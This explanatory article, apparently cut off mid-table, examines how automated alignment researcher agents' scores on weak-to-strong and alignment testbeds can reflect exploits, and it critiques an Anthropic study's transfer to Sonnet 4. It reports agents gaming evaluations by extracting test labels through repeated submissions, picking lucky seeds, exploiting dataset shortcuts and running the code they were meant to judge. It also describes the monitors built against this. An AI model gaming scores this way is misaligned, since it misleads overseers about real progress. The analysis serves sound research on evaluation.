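# Telling Genuine Alignment Method Improvements from Exploits of a Particular Testbed

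## Testbeds, scores and the ways a score can rise

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, for example by answering honestly or refusing to help with an attack. Most alignment methods are training procedures. To test one, a researcher trains a language model with it and compares the model's behaviour before and after. The comparison needs a testbed, which consists of the models, datasets, scoring rule and submission rules used to develop and score the method. By 2026 AI agents were doing part of this work. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and uses the scores to improve the methods. A team of AARs can try a hundred or more methods in a couple of days.

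A high score at the end of such a search may reflect either a genuine improvement or an exploit. A genuine improvement is a gain that persists when incidental features of the testbed change and the problem stays the same. An exploit is a gain that depends on an incidental feature of the testbed. A careful researcher can produce an exploit without noticing by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score.

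### Why researchers work on stand-ins

Alignment researchers most want to know how a deployed model will behave when it is in a position to do serious harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely test this by putting a model in that position. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw), and then judge what the results imply for the real case. Bowkis and colleagues say people are systematically unreliable at this judgement. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before later experiments reveal the mistake.

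Some testbeds stand in for systems that do not exist yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how humans could supervise models much smarter than themselves. They replaced the human with a small, weak model, trained a larger model on its labels, and measured how far the larger model outperformed the smaller one. They also listed ways in which this setup may make a method look better than it is. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily than today's large models copy a small model's. Today's models also learned from text that contains human-level answers, which may make their knowledge artificially easy to draw out.

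Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built a typical testbed for AARs on the same problem. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The three datasets consist of two-way choices about chat replies, mathematics solutions and computer programs. Each has one test set that resembles the training data and another meant to differ from it. The agents never receive the correct labels, but they can submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they like. The researchers could have picked another pair of models, another source of chat replies or a cap on submissions without changing the problem. An exploit can depend on incidental features like these.

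### Two scores

Burns and colleagues introduced the score that most weak-to-strong studies use, performance gap recovered (PGR). It needs three measurements: the teacher's accuracy, the accuracy of a large student model trained on the teacher's labels, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same model trained on correct labels.

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of items right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it matches the ceiling model.

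PGR divides by the accuracy gap between teacher and ceiling, so the smaller the gap, the more a given gain in the student's accuracy raises PGR. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a student's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, while its PGR rose from 7% to 120%. Those figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points. The result above 100% means only that the student scored higher than the "ceiling". If the teacher scores higher than the ceiling, the denominator is negative, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case.

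For failures such as deception or sycophancy there is often no teacher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, score a method by headroom closed, the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that the method covers:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resists 40% of jailbreak attempts before training and 70% after, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so the method has closed half the headroom. A method that makes the model worse gets a negative value. Headroom closed measures progress toward a perfect score, which perhaps no model of that size can reach, whereas PGR measures the student's progress toward a score that a real model reached. A PGR of 0.3 and a headroom figure of 0.3 are therefore not comparable.

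### Five ways to gain without a better method

Luck is the most ordinary way for a score to rise. Every score contains noise because it depends on which items are in the test set and on the random seed used in training. When someone tries many variants and keeps the best, its score is partly luck. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an AAR trained models under many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle.

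Test answers can also leak through the score. When each item has only two possible labels, an agent can flip its prediction on one item, resubmit, and see whether the score goes up. The agents in the same study did this for the five items they were least certain about.

A score can also rise through shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that let a method predict the label without solving the intended task. They usually come from how the dataset was assembled. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics data, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could label solutions by counting how often each answer appeared. In the programming data, the agents worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others. Neither shortcut uses a weak teacher's supervision, which the exercise was meant to study.

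A method may instead depend on a quirk of one model, or of one pairing of teacher and student. A technique that relies on the large model's untrained guesses will do well when those guesses happen to be good, but has little useful information when they are not. Wen and colleagues expect some ideas from small models to fail on large ones, and vice versa.

Finally, the score may measure the wrong property. A model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets full marks on a test that counts refusals of harmful requests. People who run AARs meet subtler versions of this problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, written after three automated research runs at Arcadia Impact, concludes that hill-climbing metrics are "often off-target from the spirit of an alignment task".

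Different checks catch different exploits:

| Source of the gain | Check that can expose it | Result if the gain is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Luck among many tries | Score the chosen method again, with new test items and new seeds | The gain shrinks |
| Leaked answers | Use new items that the developer or agent never had a way to query | The gain disappears, although the models and the type of item are the same |
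| Shortcut in the data | Use a dataset built by a different process; run an ablation | The gain disappears on the new data, or survives the loss of the part meant to produce it |
| Quirk of a model or model pair | Use models of other families and sizes | The gain appears only with the original models |
| Wrong property | Measure the same behaviour with a different instrument | The original score stays high and the new measure barely moves |

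An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method or setup to see how much of the result depends on it. On the mathematics data, the obvious ablation removes the weak teacher. A method that learned from the teacher would then score worse, while the counting trick would score as well as before.

On this testbed, it was not enough to use a test set that differed from the training data, which is the check most often relied on alone. Wen and colleagues found that ideas exploiting patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on the test sets meant to differ. The "different" programming questions were harder ones from the same collection, and a shortcut can easily keep working when the difficulty changes. Burns and colleagues took a broader precaution. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but kept their largest model, GPT-4,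 and about half of their language tasks out of that process until the end. Testing on new data and a new model guards against luck, leaks and many quirks, but it doesn't help if accuracy on such tasks is the wrong thing to measure.

### What luck is worth in points

Luck is the easiest of the five to quantify. A score reported because it was the best of many noisy scores is biased upward by a selection effect. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if each estimate was unbiased on its own.

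As a hypothetical example, suppose 150 methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and are each scored on 1,000 items. Chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. If the methods' errors are independent, the highest of the 150 scores is on average about 2.65 standard deviations, or 3.8 points, above the true value. The top method therefore appears to have an accuracy of 73.8%, although it is no better than the other 149. With a teacher accuracy of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, 3.8 points add about 0.19 to PGR, so a paper would report 0.69 for a method whose true PGR is 0.50.

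The size of the test affects the excess more than the number of methods tried. Ten times as many methods would raise the excess only to about 4.9 points, whereas cutting the test to 200 items would raise it to about 8.6. Benchmarks of that size are common, and those of Chen and colleagues average around 200 items. Chen and colleagues say that their best AAR result, the top of roughly 150 scored methods, is biased upwards for this reason, though combining several benchmarks into one score should average out part of the noise.

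The calculation's weak assumption is that the methods' scores are independent, which makes it overstate the excess. Methods developed on one testbed tend to train the same model on similar data, so they fail on the same items. A test set with many hard items therefore lowers all the scores together, which does not put one method ahead of another. Only noise that differs between methods can create a false winner. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

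Two methods with 70% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of items. If they agreed on 90% of items instead, ρ would be about 0.76, and the excess would fall from 3.8 points to 1.9, or 0.09 of PGR. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that real models built for the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark agree well beyond what their accuracy alone would imply, and that models from large automated searches over training settings are also very similar. It also proved that such similarity limits overfitting to the test set.

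With numbers like these, luck among finished methods can seriously distort the ranking of close competitors, but it cannot explain a jump as large as the one Wen and colleagues report, from 0.23 for the best hand-tuned earlier method to 0.97 for the AARs. The calculation does not account for AARs constantly using the scores of the last method to build the next one. Bounds on test reuse need separate mathematics for that case.

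### Validity

Psychologists and social scientists faced the same difficulties long before language models existed, and two of their terms are useful here. The first, construct validity, concerns whether a score measures the property it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that this question arises whenever no existing measure fully defines the quality of interest. They imagined a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Researchers could use the test to predict sweating without further justification, but they would need more evidence to claim that it measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different pattern. To support the anxiety explanation, researchers would need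 several different kinds of evidence, such as friends' ratings of tenseness and reactions to electric shock, and would also need to show that correlations predicted by the ambition explanation are absent. A benchmark named "deception" needs the same kind of support to show that it measures deception.

External validity concerns whether a result holds for other data, models and settings. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) applies the idea to studies of people. Its example is whether a preschool programme that raised the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s would, in a similar form, raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. Shadish and colleagues stress that a researcher can be right about how widely an effect holds and wrong about what to call it. For example,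 a training method that raises a refusal score on twenty different models has good external validity, even if it only teaches them to refuse everything. Model quirks are failures of external validity, and a score for the wrong property is a failure of construct validity. Shortcuts involve both, while luck and leaks leave no real effect to generalise or name.

A failed transfer also needs interpretation, because a real effect can depend on conditions that its discoverers do not fully understand. Shadish and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug Endostatin, which shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston. Other respected researchers could not repeat the result, even with doses shipped from Boston, until some of them travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug.

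The opposite mistake is to blame a method for a loss that any method would have had. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) covers weak-to-strong training of reward models, which score replies by how much people would prefer them. On test data from the same source as its training data, the best method, ANCHOR, matched a strong model trained on correct labels. On unfamiliar preference data, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels for that data. Only 0.23 of those points came from the weak supervision, and a strong model trained on correct labels from the original source would also have lost the rest.

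## Automated weak-to-strong research and its failed transfer to a production model

In April 2026 a team of nine AARs at Anthropic raised the best score on a weak-to-strong testbed from 0.23 to 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, it made no measurable difference. In more than two years of earlier work on the problem, people had repeatedly found methods that helped in one setting but not in the next.

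### Different tasks, different winners

Burns and colleagues took both teachers and students from the GPT-4 family. The largest model had roughly ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They used three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best first move, and the comparisons of replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

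The simplest method is to train the student on the teacher's labels and hope it learns the task without the teacher's mistakes. On the language datasets, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1.

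A different method then turned out to work best for each kind of task. On chess it was bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. This makes sense where a model can learn from one slightly smaller than itself but not from a much smaller one. In early experiments, bootstrapping produced only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

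On the language tasks the best remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers as well as for matching the teacher:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's predicted probabilities move away from the target. The student's own answer is its prediction rounded to yes or no, and α, the weight on that answer, rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the student's prediction rounds to "no". The combined target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0, or 15%, so training pushes the student towards "no" even though the teacher favours "yes". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain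 training.

The rounding step assumes that correct and incorrect answers are about equally common in the testbed. It sets the cut-off so that exactly half the items in each batch count as "yes", which is sensible here because Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets this way. They report that this detail usually mattered little but made a significant difference in a few settings. On data where one answer is much more common, researchers would first have to estimate the right proportion.

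Neither of these helped with reward modelling. But first training the student on the text of the replies, without labels showing which ones people preferred, raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training.

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept because none of them worked everywhere. A team that had worked only on language tasks might well have concluded that the confidence loss nearly solves the problem. Burns and colleagues also got no improvement from several standard techniques, including dropout, stronger weight decay and averaging the model's weights over training. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

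The pattern of the teacher's mistakes mattered as much as their number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that revealed the teacher's label, so the student could easily copy the teacher. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, even though the accuracy of the labels had not changed. The large gains therefore depended on the teacher making mistakes that the student could not easily learn to predict.

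EleutherAI, a research group that studies openly available models, later repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. Every model was close to perfect on four of the 25 datasets, which left nothing to measure. The student beat its teacher on the other 21. The group then tried retraining a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, changing the loss function in three ways, and using simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to replace or filter the teacher's labels. None of these modifications helped consistently.

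The confidence loss came closest, beating plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's two tests, which also account for the size of the wins and losses, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the few losses must have been comparatively large. EleutherAI estimated from the original curves that the confidence loss should do little for models of this size, so this isn't a failed replication. The replication confirms the basic effect with other models and leaves open whether the confidence loss works as well on large students outside the GPT-4 family.

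### What the student already knew

A student may also do well because it had little to learn. Burns and colleagues concede that the GPT-4 models had probably seen simple science questions much like those in one of the language datasets during pretraining. Their prompting experiments make this concern more serious. On seven language tasks, they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt without training the model. For the largest models, this came close to training on correct labels on many of the tasks. When the five examples carried the teacher's labels instead, the largest students matched or beat students given plain weak-to-strong training. If five examples are enough, the student mostly uses the teacher's thousands of labels to identify the task.

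PGR can be positive even when training made the student worse, because its zero point is the teacher's accuracy and not the untrained student's. A student that beats its teacher before training starts with a positive PGR. On chess, training on labels from much weaker teachers made some students worse than the same model with no training.

Defenders of the setup can reply that drawing out existing knowledge is the aim, since a human only needs to get a superhuman model to use the skills it has, not teach it new ones. The disagreement is then about whether knowledge that no human wrote down is as easy to draw out as knowledge that is common on the internet. Burns and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with image models. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from pictures alone, without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images. One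 student reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of about 0.42. Another recovered 0.58 of a smaller gap.

So the effect doesn't require a student that has already seen the answers. But the experiment still used human categories, so it gives no evidence about knowledge people don't have. The same concern applies to the 2026 study, where several of the best methods rely heavily on what the student can do before training.

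### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues chose their two Qwen models for convenience as much as for realism. The teacher does better than chance, the student does much better than the teacher, and each training run takes less than two hours. They drew their data from these sources:

| Dataset | Training items and similar test items | Test items meant to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
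| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Programming | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents developed their methods on the chat data. The researchers kept mathematics and programming for transfer tests, because those two were easier to exploit.

To get a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The first trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and the second only on the confident ones. The third, unsupervised elicitation, built on the student's own untrained predictions. The fourth, critic training, used reinforcement learning to make the student write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat data.

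Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each working in its own sandbox, with a shared forum for findings and a shared store for code. Each also got a short, vague research direction, such as combining weak-to-strong training with unsupervised elicitation. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that they still scored almost three times the human baseline. With directions, they reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours) at a cost of about $18,000.

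The comparison between people and agents was lopsided. Two people working eight-hour days for a week spent about 110 hours tuning existing methods, while the agents had seven times as long and were free to invent new ones. The comparison does show that $18,000 pays for a lot of search on a problem with a numerical score, but that is a more modest claim than Wen and colleagues' statement that the agents "outperform human researchers".

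The score also needs careful interpretation because the agents could submit predictions without limit. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this essentially made the test set a validation set, meaning data that developers use to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues found that using the correct labels just once, to choose when to stop training, raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15 compared with the end of training. They called this cheating and did not count it as a method. Agents that can query a scoring server hundreds of times can make many such choices.

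Capping the number of submissions did not solve this unless the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Under higher caps, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and the same exploits came back. (A server that returned only one bit, whether a submission had clearly beaten the previous best, would leak less information.) The result on the chat test set is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, even though half of the test set's sources differ from the training data.

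Wen and colleagues also checked whether the methods were accumulating tricks, which would suggest overfitting, by measuring the length and complexity of the code over time. Complexity grew at first and then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, but even a method that takes one line of code, such as choosing the most common answer, can fit a quirk.

### The EM posterior method, step by step

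The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93 on the chat data. The highest-scoring method looks for a "truth direction" in the student's internal activations, then adjusts the student until its choices stay the same when the two replies swap places. A much simpler method, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the data the teacher is most confident about, then on all of it.

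The EM posterior method scored 0.78. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values, here the correct labels, and refitting a model to those guesses. The method treats the teacher's labels as noisy and tries to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong.

1. The method gives the untrained student each pair of replies and reads off how much more probability the student puts on "A" than on "B". It repeats this with several prompt templates, and with the replies in both orders, which gives perhaps six margins per item.
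2. It describes each item by four features: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they point to the same reply as the teacher's label.
3. From these features it estimates the teacher's error rates for each item. It has no correct labels to work with, so it picks the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the untrained student's margins by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label, in the form of a probability. It sharpens the labels that look certain and softens those that don't.
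5. It trains the student on the corrected labels, puts the trained student's predictions in place of the original margins, and computes the labels again. It does this twice.

The fourth step is the important one:

P(A is better | teacher's label, margins) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × P(A is better | margins)

Suppose that, on one kind of item, the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better. If the teacher picks A but the untrained student assigns a 90% probability to B being better, the odds on A are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.26 to 1. That is a 21% probability, so the method changes the label to B. If the student assigns B only 55%, the probability of A is 66% and the label stays A. With this teacher, the label flips only when the untrained student assigns more than 70% to the reply the teacher didn't pick.

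The method thus depends on the student favouring the better of two replies by a clear margin when forced to choose, before any training. If the margins are close to zero, the corrected labels are just softened versions of the teacher's labels, and training on them should give roughly the same result as plain training. If the margins are large but wrong, the method replaces good labels with bad ones, and the procedure cannot detect this because it uses no correct labels. Qwen3-4B-Base evidently had useful margins on public chat data, but another model on other data may not.

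### Exploits that passed the out-of-distribution tests

Besides exploiting shortcuts, lucky seeds and leaked labels, the agents wrote unit tests for the programming data and ran the solutions they were supposed to judge, so neither the teacher nor the student contributed to the answer. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches.

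This happened even though the researchers had tried to protect the testbed from exploits. They had removed patterns that looked exploitable and balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. They had also used programs from many language models to avoid a bias towards any one model's style. That precaution created the shortcut in which agents grouped programs by the model that had written them.

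According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, so the known exploits don't account for the 0.97. Undetected exploits are harder to rule out, but some of the known ones were too small to matter much. If an agent extracted the labels of five items in a 1,000-item test set on which it would otherwise have guessed, it would gain two or three correct answers, or about a quarter of a percentage point. With 20 points between teacher and ceiling, PGR would rise by little more than 0.01. Extraction on a larger scale, or many rounds of seed selection, could add more.

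The more serious problem is that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and programming data also passed the out-of-distribution tests, whose items were meant to differ from the training data. The table of sources suggests that this happened because the researchers changed the questions, while the shortcuts were in the candidate answers. AIME problems differ from DAPO problems, but in a batch of attempted solutions to either, the most common answer will often be right. Similarly, programs written for very hard problems still carry the style of the models that wrote them. An out-of-distribution test can only expose shortcuts that depend on what its designers changed. The chat data was better protected in this respect because RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are separate benchmarks rather than harder items from the training source, but the agents were receiving scores on those items too.

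Wen and colleagues recommend that agents develop methods on several datasets at once, and that researchers then test the methods on datasets the agents have never worked on. Chen and colleagues held out a benchmark in this way for each of the ten alignment failures in their follow-up study.

### From chat to mathematics and programming

The transfer tests partly followed this advice. The researchers applied two methods that agents had developed on chat data to mathematics and programming. They let themselves retune settings such as learning rates, but not add or remove components. The method with the best chat score reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Anthropic puts the human baseline for programming at about half that. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

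The first method beat the human-tuned baselines on both new datasets, which is the best evidence in the study for a genuine improvement. Neither luck with the chat test items nor leaked chat labels can carry over to mathematics problems, so the method must have captured something the three tasks share.

There are still reasons for caution. Mathematics and programming are the two datasets with known shortcuts, and a student can learn a shortcut during training even if nobody designed it into the method. Retuning also gives a method some chance to adapt to the new data. Most importantly, every test used the same two Qwen models as teacher and student, so the tests could not show whether a method depended on that pair.

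The second method's failure suggests such a dependence. Wen and colleagues explain that the method relies heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which are much weaker on programming than on mathematics. They don't name the method, but their description would fit the EM posterior method well. Whichever method it was, the programming result had already shown that this kind of method does poorly when the student's untrained predictions are poor.

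### Which method went to Sonnet 4

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic was running in production, with Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a production dataset of comparisons between chat replies. Accounts disagree about what the researchers tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", a description Clark (2026) repeated in *Import AI 454*. *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, published by the news site The Decoder, refers to "the winning method".

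In the study itself, Wen and colleagues say they transferred one of the top-performing ideas to the production model and identify it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78. A different method reached 0.97 on chat and transferred to both mathematics and programming. The study's detailed account is more likely to be right than a one-line summary of it, and its explanation for the result only makes sense for a method that works with preference margins.

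According to the study, the method that failed on Sonnet 4 was a lower-ranked one, not the agents' strongest method, as the press reported. The strongest method had passed two transfer tests, but its performance on Sonnet 4 remains unknown. The Sonnet result therefore does not prove that the 0.97 was illusory, though the strongest method has not been shown to be ready for production either.

The best configuration that the researchers found improved Sonnet 4's score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They do not convert this into a PGR, and nobody else can without knowing the gap between the starting labels and the ceiling. Half a point would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap was two points, but only 0.025 if it was 20.

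### Poor elicitation or overfitting

Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step of the method. When they asked the base model behind Sonnet 4 to choose between two replies, its margins were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that the model has useful preferences that a better way of asking would bring out. They tried only one format, in which the model answers with the single token "A" or "B". They could have let the model reason before choosing, or compared the probabilities it assigned to each reply as a continuation of the conversation.

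The explanation fits how the method works. When margins are near zero, Bayes' rule returns the teacher's labels, so the gain should be close to zero. The explanation is also specific enough to test, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and they report no run in which stronger margins produced a gain. Effort also differed greatly between the two settings. The agents had spent 800 hours searching for whatever worked on one pair of small models, which would naturally favour a method suited to Qwen's margins on public chat data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they came from, and that a method transfers only if the same structure recurs.

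The two explanations therefore overlap. Even if poor elicitation is the whole story, the method as the agents wrote it depended on an incidental feature of the testbed, namely a student whose preferences are easy to read off from one token. What remains to be settled is whether the rest of the method, the estimate of the teacher's errors and the correction of labels, is sound once it has good margins to work with. Bowkis and colleagues cite this study as an example of early automation in which agents optimise a metric and people have to judge whether the underlying property has improved. Here people could replace some of that judgement with experiments:

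| Experiment | Prediction if elicitation was the problem | Prediction if the method was overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Sonnet 4's base model in richer ways and leave the rest of the method alone | The margins become informative and the gain appears | The margins become informative and there is still no gain |
| Weaken Qwen's margins on the chat data until they are as uninformative as Sonnet's | PGR falls from 0.78 to about the level of plain training | Much of the 0.78 survives, because it came from somewhere else |
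| Freeze the code and run it on a new pair of small models with informative margins and fresh chat data | Most of the gain persists | The gain shrinks or disappears |

The first experiment bears most directly on the Sonnet result. It needs a small set of comparisons with trustworthy labels, so that the researchers can check whether a new way of asking makes the margins more accurate and not just larger. They should also choose the formats in advance, because trying formats until one raises the final score would be hill-climbing on Sonnet 4.

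The method may also have failed to transfer because the production labels had few errors to correct. A half-billion-parameter teacher makes many mistakes, and Anthropic's comparison data may contain fewer. Burns and colleagues found that filtering labels stopped helping at 70% to 80% accuracy, which shows how quickly the value of cleaning up labels can fall as the labels improve. The Sonnet trial changed the model, its size, the data and the training infrastructure all at once, so it cannot separate this explanation from the others. Running the method on Sonnet 4 with the public chat data, and on Qwen with the production data, would show whether the change of model or the change of data caused the failure.

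Outsiders can't run the tests on Sonnet 4 or the production data. But they could run the test with weakened margins, which needs only the two Qwen models and the public chat data, and Wen and colleagues have released their testbed and baselines. Each training run takes under two hours, so the test would cost very little compared with the $18,000 search that produced the method.

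## Automated fixes for ten alignment failures

In the April 2026 study, agents could send answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, and every test before the production trial used the same two models. In August, Chen and colleagues gave AARs a better-protected testbed and ten separate problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks. They tested the agents' best methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations and on larger models. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of these tests.

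According to the abstract, automating alignment research may soon be practical for "well-characterized failures", which people already know how to measure. Several ablations in the appendices show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks.

### From proposal to score

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model of two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the literature. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an AAR proposed a training method, wrote it up and waited for an automated monitor to approve the code. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate evaluator, which returned the scores. In most runs, the AARs tried between 150 and 220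 methods.

The agents submit a trained model and never see a test question, so they cannot extract labels by flipping one answer at a time, as they did in April. They can still raise a score by luck or by methods that have little to do with the failure. The testbed has five main safeguards against this.

Each run's score is the geometric mean of the headroom closed on three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. Suppose a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the headroom. The ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is 33%. Raising the weakest result from 10% to 20% lifts the geometric mean to 42%, whereas raising the strongest from 90% to 100% lifts it to 34%. If any benchmark stays at or below the untrained model's level, the score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by perfecting a trick that works on only one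 benchmark.

This protection depends on how varied the benchmarks are. All three deception benchmarks are parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Two of the three benchmarks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, come from an online game called Tensor Trust. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model replies to check that the labels were right and that low scores came from misbehaviour rather than confusion. They also required each benchmark to differ from the others in topic, data source, scorer or kind of interaction. A shortcut that comes from a shared source could still go undetected despite these checks.

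A model can also look safer because it has become less capable overall. The evaluator therefore runs three capability tests: 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether replies follow precise instructions. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lies entirely below the untrained model's.

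That rule is lenient, because with samples this small a drop has to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator rejects anything. IFEval scores fell for the reported method on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is within the noise by itself, but if training had no effect on instruction-following, about half of the ten scores should have risen. Some failures share a target model and therefore a baseline, so ten drops are less surprising than they would be if the results were independent. The August version of the paper concludes that the methods work "while preserving general capabilities". In a later version, and in the summary that Chen and colleagues posted on Anthropic's research blog, the wording is "largely preserving", which fits the IFEval results better.

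For each failure, the researchers also held out one benchmark, storing its data under a user account that only the evaluator can read. The held-out benchmark has to test the same mechanism as the others in a new setting. For deception, that mechanism is lying under pressure. Lying because of an instruction is a different mechanism, and the study doesn't test whether the fix also works for it.

The researchers used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to take forward to the audits and the larger models. As they acknowledge, this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice, so the chosen methods' scores on it are probably a little too high. This problem doesn't affect the results for the top method on each leaderboard, which the researchers identified without looking at the held-out scores. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model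 on the held-out benchmark.

The fourth safeguard is a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, that reviews the code of every method before training. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, train on text written by the AAR or another frontier model, or use a larger model to generate data. Without the ban on training on frontier models' text, an AAR could have written good answers for the target model to copy, and the score would mostly have measured how well Claude behaves. Any edit to approved code needs a new review.

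Finally, the AAR writes a short paper about its method before training. The paper explains why the method should work, describes the loss function, data and training settings, and cites at least five earlier works. A second monitor checks the text against the code, and the system then freezes it so the AAR can't invent a new rationale once it knows the score. This gives part of the benefit of preregistration, but the paper contains no numerical prediction that could fail. The researchers also still report the highest-scoring of about 150 methods for each failure, and freezing the descriptions doesn't correct for a lucky score.

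### Results beyond the development benchmarks

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom on the benchmarks the agents worked on. Chen and colleagues then ran the following tests:

| Failure | Headroom closed in development | Held-out test | Original model → larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B |
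| Deception | 82% | DeceptionBench | Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | 79% | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B |
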